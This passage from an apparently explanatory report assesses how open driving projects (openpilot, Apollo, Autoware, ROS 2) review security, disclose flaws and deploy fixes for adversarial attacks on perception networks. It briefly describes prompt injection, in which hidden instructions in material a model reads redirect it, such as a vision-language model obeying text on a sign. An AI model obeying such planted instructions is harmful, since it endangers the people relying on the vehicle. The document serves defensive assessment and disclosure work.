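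## Checking how an open project reviews its security

If a flaw is in a part from an open project, the assessor needs to know how that project looks for flaws. A project that tests its networks against attacks might have caught this one, and may catch the next one before it reaches other vehicles.

| What to look for | Good evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private reporting channel | A current policy with an address and a response time | Whether anyone answers |
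| Published advisories | Dated notices that name the affected versions and the fix | An empty list can mean no flaws, no reports or no publishing |
| Threat model, an analysis of who might attack and how | The document, with the release it covers | Whether the developers dealt with the threats |
| Independent audit | An outside report with its scope, date and version | Everything outside the scope |
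| Dependency tracking | An SBOM for each release, checked against known flaws | Trained networks, if the SBOM omits them |
| Signed updates | A device that rejects an altered file, including an altered network | Flaws in the files the developers signed |
| Release tests | Public test code and results for that release | Situations that no test covers |
| Robustness tests of the perception model | Attacks designed on the new network, with results for the whole vehicle | Attacks that nobody tried |

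Only the robustness tests deal directly with adversarial patterns, so a project could pass every other check and still release a network that a sticker can fool.

An assessor who finds no security policy should write "no policy found", with the date and the places searched. "No review done" is a much stronger statement and needs confirmation from the maintainers, because a review may be unpublished. In 2019, for example, a security firm analysed part of Autoware's code, but nobody published the report, so a search of the repository would have missed it.

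The next table applies the checklist to four projects as of December 2026, with the date of the evidence in brackets. "Not established" means the evidence described below doesn't settle the point. In that case, the assessor should look in the project's current repository and ask its maintainers.

| Check | openpilot | Apollo | Autoware | ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reporting channel | Probably; a fork's policy gives comma's addresses (2024) | Not established | Not established | Yes, for a defined set of packages (undated) |
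| Published advisories | One entry in a public database, none established from comma (2026) | Not established | Not established | The policy provides for vulnerability IDs (undated) |
| Threat model | A hazard analysis, which concerns safety more than attackers (undated) | Not established | For part of an older generation, unpublished (2019) | Not established |
| Independent audit | An outside review of the device and its software (2022) | University code scans only (2025) | The 2019 analysis and university code scans (2025) | Not established |
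| Dependency tracking | An outside scan only (2025) | An outside scan only (2025) | An outside scan only (2025) | Not established |
| Signed updates | Doubtful for network files (2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Release tests | Yes (undated) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Robustness tests of the perception model | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not applicable, as ROS 2 has no driving network |

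### openpilot's safety layer

openpilot runs its driving network on comma's device, but the device's commands reach the car only through the panda, a small microcontroller with its own firmware. The panda forwards a steering, accelerator or brake command only if the command obeys fixed rules. It sends nothing at all until the software selects a safety mode. As comma explains in its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda starts to accept commands when the driver turns on cruise control and stops when the driver cancels it or presses the brake.

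comma's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. comma takes its steering limit from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. At maximum actuation, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

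A fork's undated copy of comma's *opendbc* README lists the unusually strict checks on the code that enforces these rules. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, looks for common errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for avoiding error-prone constructions in C. Each supported car variant has its own tests, and together these must run every line of the safety code. Another test plants MISRA violations to check that the tool finds them.

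A second README, *Welcome to panda*, describes further tests on every active version of the panda hardware, including checks that it receives, sends and forwards messages correctly. Before each release of openpilot, comma also runs tests in software, on hardware and in cars.

This is good evidence that the safety layer does what its programmers intended, but weaker evidence that they chose the right limits, because a test can run every line of code and still check it against a poor rule. comma says it follows ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and aims to comply with US vehicle safety rules, but these are its own claims. It gives no warranty that openpilot is fit for any purpose.

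### Whether safety depends on the network

comma claims in the blog post that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, or on anything else that runs on the EON, its device at the time. It invites users to change the models, controls and sensors as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

The claim is right in the sense of functional safety, which in ISO 26262 means protection against malfunctions such as a crashed program or a corrupted command. If the network suddenly outputs a command for a violent turn, the panda blocks it whatever the cause. The same rules apply if an attacker takes over the computer, provided the attacker can't also replace the panda's firmware. An assessor can therefore check these limits on a fork without knowing anything about its network. They should also confirm that the panda runs release firmware, because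 owners can install their own build.

But comma's safety model also requires the driver to pay attention at all times, and the software that monitors the driver runs on the device rather than the panda. Part of that software uses a neural network to process images from a camera that faces the driver. A pattern on the road won't affect that camera, but a fork that weakens the monitoring would remove a protection that the panda can't replace.

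A bigger gap appears when a deceived network steers within the limits. Suppose the car is driving straight, then accelerates sideways at a constant rate. To move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, it must accelerate at about 2.5 m/s². After *t* seconds it has moved (*t*/0.9)² metres sideways.

| Driver takes over after | Distance the car has moved sideways |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 metres |
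| 0.9 seconds | 1.0 metre |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.8 metres |
| 2.5 seconds | 7.7 metres |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the line in about 0.85 seconds. That is about as long as the road patch by Sato and colleagues took on average, and well within the 2.5 seconds they allowed for a driver to react.

The calculation is rough because real steering takes time to build up and a driver with both hands on the wheel may react faster. Sato's group also tested old versions. Even so, the limit gives drivers a chance to correct the car if they are alert, but very little chance if they react slowly.

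A tighter limit wouldn't solve the problem. To give the driver 2.5 seconds before the car moved one metre, comma would have to cut the permitted sideways acceleration to 0.32 m/s², about an eighth of the present figure. If the same limit applied in bends, a car at 108 km/h couldn't follow any curve with a radius under 2.8 kilometres, including many on motorways.

The panda also can't make the car act. In the blog post, comma argues that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system, because the driver must never rely on the car to act. If an attack hides the car ahead, openpilot may fail to brake without breaking any of the panda's rules, and only the driver can then prevent a crash.

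So comma's claim holds for sudden, violent commands and for commands sent after the driver has braked, but not for the attacks that matter most here, in which the network misreads the road and outputs commands that look normal. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its perception isn't good enough.

### What comma requires of forks

comma tells developers of forks not to disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. A fork that changes any of the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for whatever it changed, and pass them all.

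comma's penalty is to ban the fork and its users from its servers, which doesn't stop anyone driving with the fork. An assessor should therefore compare the fork's safety code with comma's and run the tests. A fork can also follow every rule and still use a driving network that comma has never tested, because none of the rules concerns the network's resistance to attack.

### Security reports about openpilot

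comma appears to have a private channel for reports. dragonpilot's *Security Policy*, from an openpilot fork whose owner archived it in February 2024, sends suspected vulnerabilities to two comma addresses. That is indirect evidence about comma, and it raises a question about the fork. If dragonpilot's own changes caused a flaw, comma would receive the report but might have no reason to fix it.

A case from 2022 gives some idea of how comma handles reports. An outside reviewer tested the device's permissions, core processes and remote login. The write-up, CXSecurity's *Comma Openpilot Insecure Default Configuration*, describes the product as fairly solid and notes that comma's developers made changes after the reviewer sent suggestions.

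NVD's *CVE-2026-12191* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the second case, a flaw in how openpilot 0.11 loads its network files. The file format can hold program code as well as data, so an attacker with local access could replace a file and run their own code on the device. According to NVD, comma did not respond when told of the flaw.

According to the reporter's account, VulDB's *Comma AI Openpilot 0.11 Deserialization*, the report was submitted in May 2026 and accepted in June. The reporter demonstrated the flaw in a simplified copy of the loading code on an ordinary computer, not on a comma device. The reporter recommends a safer file format, or digital signatures that the device checks before it loads a network.

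One unanswered report doesn't prove that comma ignores security, especially given its response in 2022. An assessor can check whether later releases verify the network files and whether comma has since replied. A signature would stop an outsider from swapping the network, but comma's own signed network could still be vulnerable to a road patch.

### What became of Autoware's security work

Apex.AI, which develops vehicle software, proposed the threat analysis of Autoware at a meeting of Autoware's technical steering committee in May 2019. That August, the robot security firm Alias Robotics analysed Apex.AI's code and parts of Autoware.Auto, the generation of Autoware then in development.

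The outcome emerged only the following year, when the forum user LiyouZhou asked in the thread *Secure development lifecycle process on Autoware* whether the proposal had led to anything. An Apex.AI representative replied that Alias Robotics had found a few threats and ways to attack the Autoware.Auto code, and had proposed a plan to deal with them. Apex.AI had meant to publish the full report, but it hadn't finished the fixes and was giving priority to its own product. It offered to share the Autoware part with anyone who would commit to fixing the flaws, but nobody in the thread accepted.

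This review found real problems, but an assessor can't tell which threats it covered, whether anyone dealt with them, or how much of the code it examined is still in today's Autoware. So it shouldn't count as a threat model for a current vehicle.

Separately, an entry in Autoware.Auto's issue tracker listed plans for three guidance documents, on security in C++, security when building on ROS 2, and the physical security of in-vehicle computers. A developer wrote in the same forum thread that the entry had received no response and that most developers were busy with automated valet parking. Neither the thread nor the tracker entry shows that anyone completed the documents.

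Later the Autoware Foundation announced that AutoCrypt, an automotive cybersecurity company, had joined. The foundation linked AutoCrypt's work to a new Safety Assurance working group and expected the company's experts to identify and resolve outstanding issues. It also said the project might later add AutoCrypt's tools to its automated build process. The announcement reports no completed audit or fix, and until AutoCrypt or the foundation publishes one, the membership shows only an intention to review Autoware's security.

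### Apollo's lab and its monitoring

Baidu may do much of its security review inside the company. Charice reported in *Baidu unveils Apollo 2.5, wins 100th partner BYD* that Baidu set up an Apollo Automotive Cybersecurity Lab in April 2018. Knowing that the lab exists doesn't tell an assessor which releases it has tested, so they would have to ask Baidu for results. Baidu's developers have at least engaged with outside researchers, confirming the attacks that Hong and colleagues reported.

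Apollo also monitors itself while it runs. According to *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0* (Gopal, 2024), the December 2024 release has more than 150 safety monitoring items, which cover hardware, software and abnormal behaviour. This monitoring can catch a dead sensor or a stalled program, but a network that confidently overlooks a traffic cone may show no sign of a fault.

Under its *Apollo Disclaimer*, Baidu may license the platform's code strictly for testing, and provides it "as is" with no guarantee that it is free of defects. A company that puts Apollo in a vehicle therefore needs its own evidence of review and can't rely on Baidu's.

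### How far ROS 2's policy reaches

Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the clearest of the four projects' policies. Researchers report flaws to a private list of security officers, who normally reply within two business days. The officers send the researcher a risk assessment and, where applicable, an expected date for the fix. The researcher should keep the flaw private until there is a fix or at least 90 days have passed. According to the forum post *ROS 2 Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the ROS 2 Security Working Group drafted the policy.

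ROS 2's vulnerability disclosure policy covers only the ROS 2 Common Packages, a defined list of the system's own components. It would apply to a flaw in how one of these packages delivers messages, but not to a flaw in Autoware's detector, its weights or its start-up settings, even though Autoware runs on ROS 2. For software outside the list, the working group may help find the people responsible, but it promises only its best effort.

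Open Robotics also promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the policy and the law. The promise excludes tests on operating robots without the owner's consent, so it wouldn't protect an assessor who attacked someone else's working vehicle without permission. If a project has no reporting channel of its own, researchers can report privately to ASRG, an automotive security group.

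### What researchers have found in the code

Several groups have looked for flaws in open driving software, some by studying the projects' records and others by scanning or running the code. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes two studies of such records. Garcia and colleagues examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware and identified 13 root causes. Tang and colleagues collected 235 openpilot bugs from 1,293 proposed code changes and 694 reported issues. About 31% of the openpilot bugs concerned the interface with particular car models, and about 26% concerned planning and control.

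Bug records also reflect where developers spend their time. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that changes to how modules work together made up 12.4% of Apollo's fixes and 4.6% of Autoware's. The study suggests that Apollo has to stay compatible with a wider range of hardware and software. Many fixes in one area may therefore mean that it has many flaws, or only that many people work on it.

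*DriveFuzz* (2022) tested Autoware in a simulator using fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied tests, and steered the tests towards scenes in which the car drove badly. It found 17 previously unknown bugs and one known one. Autoware's developers had confirmed eight when the paper appeared. The bugs affected sensing, perception, planning and control, and most caused collisions. Fuzzing can find dangerous behaviour that a code scan would miss, although testing varied traffic scenes is different from testing patterns designed to fool a network.

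*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* compared three projects using automated scanners. Flawfinder searched the C and C++ code, Bandit searched the Python code, and Semgrep searched both the projects' own code and their third-party libraries.

| | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ files scanned | 1,957 | 605 | 432 |
| Flawfinder warnings | 604 | 26 | 310 |
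| Python files scanned | 314 | 25 | 481 |
| Bandit warnings | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
| Semgrep findings in the project's code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Semgrep findings in third-party libraries | 91 | 0 | 1 |

These counts don't rank the projects by security. Flawfinder and Bandit together raised 1,489 warnings about openpilot, 26 times as many as Semgrep. The study also lists 1,179 "vulnerable" Python files for openpilot, but it scanned only 481, so that column must count warnings rather than files. Most of those warnings concern the handling of exceptional conditions, a label Bandit also gives to the ordinary assert statements throughout test code. Autoware Core is also only the smaller part of Autoware.

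Apollo depends on more than 1,500 libraries. The 91 findings about these libraries are more useful because an assessor can look up each one, check whether the vehicle uses the affected function, and install a corrected version.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tracked flaws over time by running a scanner called CodeQL on 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware and the driving simulator AirSim. They found 12 of the 37 types of weakness they searched for. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a wrong value, made up 59.6% of the findings, and poor checking of input made up 16.1%.

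The findings clustered in code related to perception, such as Apollo's lidar drivers. They were programming errors, not weaknesses in what a neural network had learned. In Autoware, for example, the code that trims a selected area to fit inside an image could accept an area that extended past the edge if the sum of two numbers overflowed.

Flaws often stayed in the code for more than six months, across several releases. That period mostly measures how long they went unnoticed, since they may not have been reported. Cheng and colleagues have much less evidence on how quickly developers fix a flaw once they know about it. The researchers reported six issues, choosing frequent ones they were most confident were real. Autoware's developers fixed the two in their code within a month. The paper reports no fix for the four in Apollo.

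Updating third-party libraries sometimes removed many flaws at once. In Apollo 9.0, serious findings in files brought in during the build fell by 51, but those in Apollo's own code rose. An assessor comparing two releases should therefore count the two sources separately, because a drop in the total can hide new flaws in the project's own code.

None of these studies measures how a project reviews its perception models. Tang and colleagues come closest, with a category for bugs in openpilot's neural networks, but they counted reported problems, not any tests comma ran before a release. The studies also don't record how often a project designed an attack on a new network or delayed a release because the attack worked. An assessor can't infer from a clean code scan that anyone has tested a network this way.

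### Whether openness helps defenders or attackers

Supporters of open code argue that many people can inspect it and report what they find. Critics reply that attackers can inspect it too, and that a small group of maintainers may not keep up with the reports. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges both points. It also notes that companies such as Waymo and Tesla have dedicated security staff, but that outsiders can't evaluate the companies' code.

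For ordinary software flaws, the evidence favours openness, but public code helps only if someone examines it and the maintainers act on the findings. Outside researchers found the excess permissions in Apollo, the driving bugs in Autoware and the file-loading flaw in openpilot. Two Autoware flaws disappeared within a month of being reported. Yet many flaws lasted through several public releases, and the openpilot record shows no reply to one report.

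None of these studies scanned a closed driving system with the same tools, so they can't show whether Tesla's or Waymo's code has fewer flaws, or whether those companies fix flaws sooner.

The balance is less favourable for neural networks. Gradients from published weights made the attack by Cao and colleagues far more successful, but there is no comparable evidence that publication has led the projects to release more robust networks. Academics have designed attacks on openpilot and Apollo, but public evidence doesn't show that either project now tests each new release against them.

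The projects can't recall weights they have published, but they could publish attack tests with each new network. Other developers who use the network could then run the same tests with their own camera, preprocessing and thresholds. An assessor can use the public weights to test the network before it goes into a vehicle, without waiting for the project to publish tests.

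## Reporting and fixing a flaw in a shared part

An assessor who confirms a flaw in a shared part has to tell everyone who can fix it or whose vehicles contain it. One report is enough if the flaw is in one carmaker's own code, but a flaw in an image sensor may have to be reported to the sensor maker, several camera brands, module suppliers, carmakers and university laboratories.

The usual method is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the developers prepare a fix, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period. This works best when one company controls the product. With a shared part, there may be no full list of users.

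### Finding everyone who uses the part

| Where the flaw is | Who can correct the part | Who else needs to know | Why the maker may not know every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | The sensor maker | Camera makers, module suppliers, carmakers | Other companies build the sensor into their own products and resell it |
| Supplier vision module | The supplier | Every carmaker with the same generation and release | The supplier knows its customers, but perhaps not which release each car still runs |
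| Reference design | The company that publishes it | Companies and laboratories that built from it | Anyone can follow a public design without telling its publisher |
| Open code or weights | The project's maintainers | Forks, projects that copied a module, vehicle operators | People can download and copy the files without registering |

*RollBack* (2022) is about an attack on car key fobs rather than on perception, but it shows how hard it can be to find the right company to contact. After the attack worked on one car, the researchers hesitated to contact its maker because they couldn't say which other models were vulnerable. They tested more cars until they found two or three vulnerable systems with different chips from the same key fob supplier. They then approached two suppliers, Omron and NXP. Omron never answered the messages they sent through its contact forms.

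NXP met the researchers in March 2022 and agreed that the flaw was real. But it was in the car's receiver, which other companies make, so cars with other brands of key fob could have it too. NXP then helped the researchers reach the carmakers through Auto-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about security threats and includes most carmakers. An assessor who doesn't know which carmakers use a part can also contact them through such a group. Laboratories and developers of forks are less likely to belong to one, so the assessor may need to publish a notice to reach them.

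*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes an infrared attack on traffic signs. The researchers reported it to the carmakers Mercedes and Tesla, the module supplier Mobileye, and the sensor makers Sony and onsemi. They had good reason to include the sensor makers, because in an indoor test, nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera, the Leopard model from Apollo's reference design. The researchers expect similar results from other CMOS sensors, which respond similarly to near-infrared light. But a sensor maker can't add a filter to a camera that another company builds, so the camera makers need the report as well.

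Reporting a flaw in an open model requires another list of contacts. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on networks that map the road as the car drives. The researchers sent the details and possible countermeasures to the models' maintainers and to relevant companies, and planned to publish them on the project's website. A public page can reach users the maintainers don't know about, but attackers can read it too.

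Contact details also go out of date. NXP has bought the automotive software company TTTech Auto and will shut down the company's old addresses for security reports, according to TTTech Auto's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. An assessor should check who now owns a part before sending anyone the details of an unfixed flaw.

### How companies responded

Two studies of driving systems counted how many companies replied to reports of a flaw. UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* gives the count for the road patch that steered openpilot, and Cao and colleagues give the count for the altered objects that camera and lidar both missed.

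| Attack | Companies told | Replies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch on openpilot | 13 | 10, or 77% | Began investigations |
| Objects hidden from camera and lidar | 31 | 19 by May 2021, or 18 by January 2022 | Most were investigating whether the attack affected them, and some met the researchers |
| Patches on signs, tested on four cars | The makers of all four | Not published | Agreed with the researchers to keep the models anonymous |
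| Infrared light on signs | 5 | None reported | None reported |

The number of replies to Cao and colleagues can't have fallen between the two dates, so one figure is wrong or the team changed what it counted. Either way, the reply rate is about 60%. Together, the first two studies received replies to 28 or 29 of 44 reports, roughly two thirds.

Neither account names a company that found its product vulnerable or changed it. A company that replies to a security report has read it but may not have fixed anything. It was also hard for the companies to tell whether their products were vulnerable, because the researchers had demonstrated the attacks on openpilot, Apollo and Autoware rather than on each company's own system. An assessor can help by sending the attack file, the source model and the test conditions, so that the company can repeat the test.

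Developers have responded more clearly to reports about their own products. Tesla acknowledged McAfee's attack with an altered speed sign but declined to fix the older hardware, while Autoware's developers fixed two ordinary code flaws within a month. Before reporting those flaws, Cheng and colleagues checked that they were still in the latest development version and grouped similar ones together. The equivalent check for an attack on a network is to test it against the newest weights before writing to the maintainers.

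### What anonymity costs

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results, including the maker of the car that two patches fooled every time. Under the agreement they reached during disclosure, they listed five models in their paper, four they tested and one they didn't, without identifying the untested one. They describe this as the least anonymity that would protect the companies.

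Such an agreement can make carmakers more willing to work with researchers, and it avoids pointing attackers to a particular car before its maker has had time to act. But owners had no part in it, and without other information, someone who drives one of the five models can only assume a one-in-five chance that theirs is the vulnerable one.

Leaving a vulnerable car unnamed does more harm if the weakness is in a supplier's module, because another carmaker that uses the module could read the paper without learning that it should test its own cars. Wang and colleagues describe reports to carmakers but none to suppliers. The vulnerable car's maker could tell the supplier, which could then warn its other customers, but the paper doesn't show whether this happened. Outsiders also can't check whether a later update fixed the problem, because they don't know which car to test.

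A better agreement would hide the car's name for a fixed period but let the researchers tell the module's supplier immediately. The supplier could then warn its other customers, identifying the affected modules by generation and software release without naming the car. Fixing a car's perception network may take longer than the 90-day minimum in ROS 2's policy, because the carmaker has to retest the vehicle after the fix.

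### Why vulnerability databases fit poorly

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each published flaw an identifier, so companies can confirm they are discussing the same one. The list suits a flaw such as the way openpilot 0.11 loads network files, because that flaw has an affected version and a possible correction. An adversarial weakness is harder to list because nearly every neural network has some form of it, and there may be no corrected version to name.

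In March 2020, CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note about the whole class of weakness. It concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss. Suppose a trained network *f* gives the input *x* the label *y*. The weakness is that an attacker can find another input *x*′ such that

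|*x* − *x*′| < ε, but *f*(*x*′) is a different label of the attacker's choice.

Here ε is a small limit on the change. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the algorithm rather than to a product. As one example of the flaw's effects, it cited stickers that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

A carmaker can't tell from such a general note whether a particular module is vulnerable. The note lists no vendors, and CERT/CC notified none. Its severity score is 0, but the fields used to calculate it are blank, so the zero doesn't mean that the weakness is harmless. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended training and testing models on adversarial inputs and building protections into the surrounding system.

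NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against listing such weaknesses under individual models. The company would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem was specific enough for an identifier to help users fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because all models can be fooled. When a model reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit, NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or limit hostile inputs. It allows a possible exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor.

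That argument works better for an online service than for a car. A service can restrict who sends it queries, but anyone who can put up a poster can send an input to a car's camera. Some failures are also quite specific, such as the EyeQ3 camera's misreading of McAfee's altered sign. Other carmakers could have used an identifier for that module to work out what to check. NVIDIA also supplies driving computers and models, so it has a commercial interest in where the responsibility falls.

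Microsoft (2023) uses a broader definition for reports about its own products. It treats an altered input as a vulnerability if it consistently causes wrong outputs and has a demonstrable effect on security. A single mistake by the model doesn't qualify. A similar rule for cars would cover an adversarial patch that repeatedly changes what the vehicle does, but not a single misread frame.

Discussions within the CVE programme have been closer to NVIDIA's view. According to CVE Board (2025) minutes, a working group concluded that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The group's draft guidance concentrated on file-loading flaws and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A flaw that makes a vision-language model follow instructions on a sign might therefore be easier to list as a CVE than one that lets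 a sticker confuse a detector.

Few existing CVE entries concern attacks of either kind. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used an AI system to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, as adversarial AI. That category covers more than attacks on cameras, and the count is approximate because the sorting was automated.

In a separate catalogue of weakness types, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* includes CWE-1039, which covers systems that inadequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their input. This entry helps researchers label reports consistently, but it doesn't identify vulnerable products. In the April 2026 version, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to separate AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them.

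Since April 2026, a company has been able to add information about its own products to the CVE entry for a flaw in a part it got from elsewhere. Siemens, which advocated the change, gives the example of a flaw in TPM 2.0, a design for security chips, that some of its products inherited. A carmaker could do the same to confirm that its cars contain a flawed module, provided the flaw has a CVE entry.

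The second change is FLARE-AI, a public reporting system described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A user can use one form to report a flaw to developers, government agencies and independent coordinators. CERT/CC can then look for other affected vendors, contact them and issue CVE identifiers. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors have it. Carnegie Mellon gives no example of a driving flaw handled this way, so the system's usefulness for cars is unproven.

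Even a listed flaw can be hard to connect to a particular vehicle. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) describe gaps in how entries identify affected products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST would add detail to its backlog of older entries only as resources allowed. An assessor should search for the shared part as well as the vehicle, then ask the supplier.

### Duties in force in late 2026

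Most vehicle cybersecurity duties fall on the carmaker, which passes them to suppliers through contracts. The table summarises the main texts as adopted. Their scope and dates can change, so an assessor should check for amendments.

| Text | Does it reach suppliers? | Does it reach open projects? | Does it reach attacks on perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Through the carmaker | Only through a carmaker that uses the code | Possibly, but it sets no specific test |
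| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Through the carmaker | Only through a carmaker that uses the code | Only when the fix is a software update |
| ISO/SAE 21434, on security engineering | Yes, if they adopt it or a contract requires it | Only through a company that uses the code | A risk analysis can include them |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in vehicles | Yes, if they adopt it or a contract requires it | Only through a company that uses the code | It covers unsafe AI outputs, but security is mainly a matter for other standards |
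| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not for products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation | Light duties for organisations that support open software | Not by name |
| US connected-vehicle rule | It restricts suppliers linked to China or Russia | It exempts most open-source software | No |

UN Regulation 155 gives an assessor the strongest grounds for asking a carmaker to act. To get type approval, the permission to sell a vehicle model, the carmaker must show that it monitors threats, responds to vulnerabilities within a reasonable time and manages risks from suppliers. It must also report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. The EU has applied these rules to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States doesn't use the UN approval system.

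The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor. An altered road sign could arguably fit that description, although the attacker never touches the car. Gao, in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, argues that vehicle rules focus on the car and its parts and neglect attacks from its surroundings. The gearbox example supports that criticism, but the general duty to assess threats allows an authority to ask about altered signs.

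Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to record the approved software versions and identify the vehicles that need an update. These records could show how much of one carmaker's fleet has a flaw, although outsiders can't normally see them. The regulation controls how a carmaker delivers an update but doesn't require it to develop one for every weakness.

ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for customers and suppliers to agree on who will do each security task. An assessor should ask whether that agreement specifies who retrains a network, who tests the result and who warns other customers.

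The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products with digital elements, but excludes those already covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. It is less clear how this exclusion applies to a device such as comma's, which owners add to finished cars. The Act also has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The Autoware Foundation may fit that definition.

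A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but doesn't face the fines that apply to manufacturers. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026. A laboratory demonstration alone wouldn't count as active exploitation. Most other duties, including telling the maintainer of a component about a flaw found in it, begin in December 2027.

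The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles restricts communication systems and automated driving software linked to China or Russia, with the software limits starting in model year 2027. The driving software provisions cover Levels 3 to 5, but not Level 2 driver assistance. The open-source exemption doesn't cover code that a company has modified for proprietary use and not shared. The rule gives carmakers a reason to trace their suppliers, but it doesn't address how well the technology resists attacks, so a detector from a permitted supplier can still misread a doctored sign.

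US recall rules apply more directly to suppliers. If original equipment used by several carmakers has a safety defect, both the equipment maker and the carmakers must report it to the road safety regulator. The rules don't specify whether vulnerability to a printed pattern counts as a defect, so an assessor would need evidence of how the vulnerability affects the whole vehicle.

### Who can deploy each fix

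The company that develops a fix often can't install it. For example, a supplier may retrain a network, but the carmaker still has to test it in each vehicle and send out the update. The order in the table is approximate, because a simple recall can be quicker than a difficult software change.

| Fix | Who can deploy it | Likely speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or switch off the affected function | Carmaker or fleet operator | Fastest if the vehicle accepts remote changes | Drivers lose some assistance |
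| Add a system-level check | Carmaker or developer of the driving stack | Moderate | False alarms can cause unnecessary braking |
| Retrain the network | Its developer, then each carmaker or operator | Moderate to slow | The new network may fail on other patterns |
| Update the ISP | Camera or chip maker, with the carmaker | Moderate to slow | The update changes the input to every network that uses the camera |
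| Replace the sensor or add a filter | Carmaker, through workshops or a recall | Slow | Cost, and possible loss of performance |
| Use different parts | Carmaker, usually in a later model | Slowest | It doesn't help cars already on the road |

Retraining is attractive because it needs no new hardware, but it may leave much of the weakness in place. In the near-infrared study's tests on digital images, training on adversarial examples cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to 63%, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the best of six existing defences when that defence was kept from harming normal performance.

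Updating the image signal processor (ISP) makes sense when the flaw is in the ISP itself, such as poor handling of inconsistent exposures. It is less reliable for protecting a weak neural network. CERT/CC warned that defences based on preprocessing the input or hiding the gradient don't work against an attacker who knows about them.

System-level checks can reduce the harm before anyone has a better network. A carmaker could limit how far a single sign reading can raise the car's speed, or require a second source to confirm the reading. Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars that view the same area from different positions, and perhaps radar. They expect this to make their attack harder to design, but not to eliminate it. Extra sensors would also take much longer to install than a software limit on speed increases.

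Replacing hardware is sometimes the only way to remove a physical weakness, but it can have side effects, such as poorer night vision with an infrared filter. Switching to a different part would remove a flaw specific to the old one, but a new supplier doesn't guarantee protection, because the evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed.

In its 2014 *Five Star Automotive Cyber Safety Framework*, the volunteer security group I Am The Cavalry warned that makers of cars without remote updates must either pay for a recall or leave critical flaws in place. The group also asked carmakers to keep their supply chains traceable so that they could fix problems faster.

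### When the fix stops before the last vehicle

A fix to a shared part could fail to reach a fork or another project that has copied the part. Autoware, for example, has a copy of Apollo's lidar network. Suppose Baidu retrained the network to detect the altered cube that its older version missed, then published the new weights. An Apollo operator could install them after testing, but an Autoware vehicle that uses the copied network would still have the old weights.

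Autoware's package links to specific versions of Apollo's files, so its maintainers would have to change the links to point to the new weights, convert the files, and check that the converted network still gave the right results. Each vehicle operator would then have to download the new version and, if necessary, rebuild the inference engine for the vehicle's processor.

If an operator had fine-tuned the old network, replacing its weights would discard that extra training, so the operator would need to repeat it on the new network and test the result. The setting could still read "apollo" throughout this process, even on a vehicle that had received no fix.

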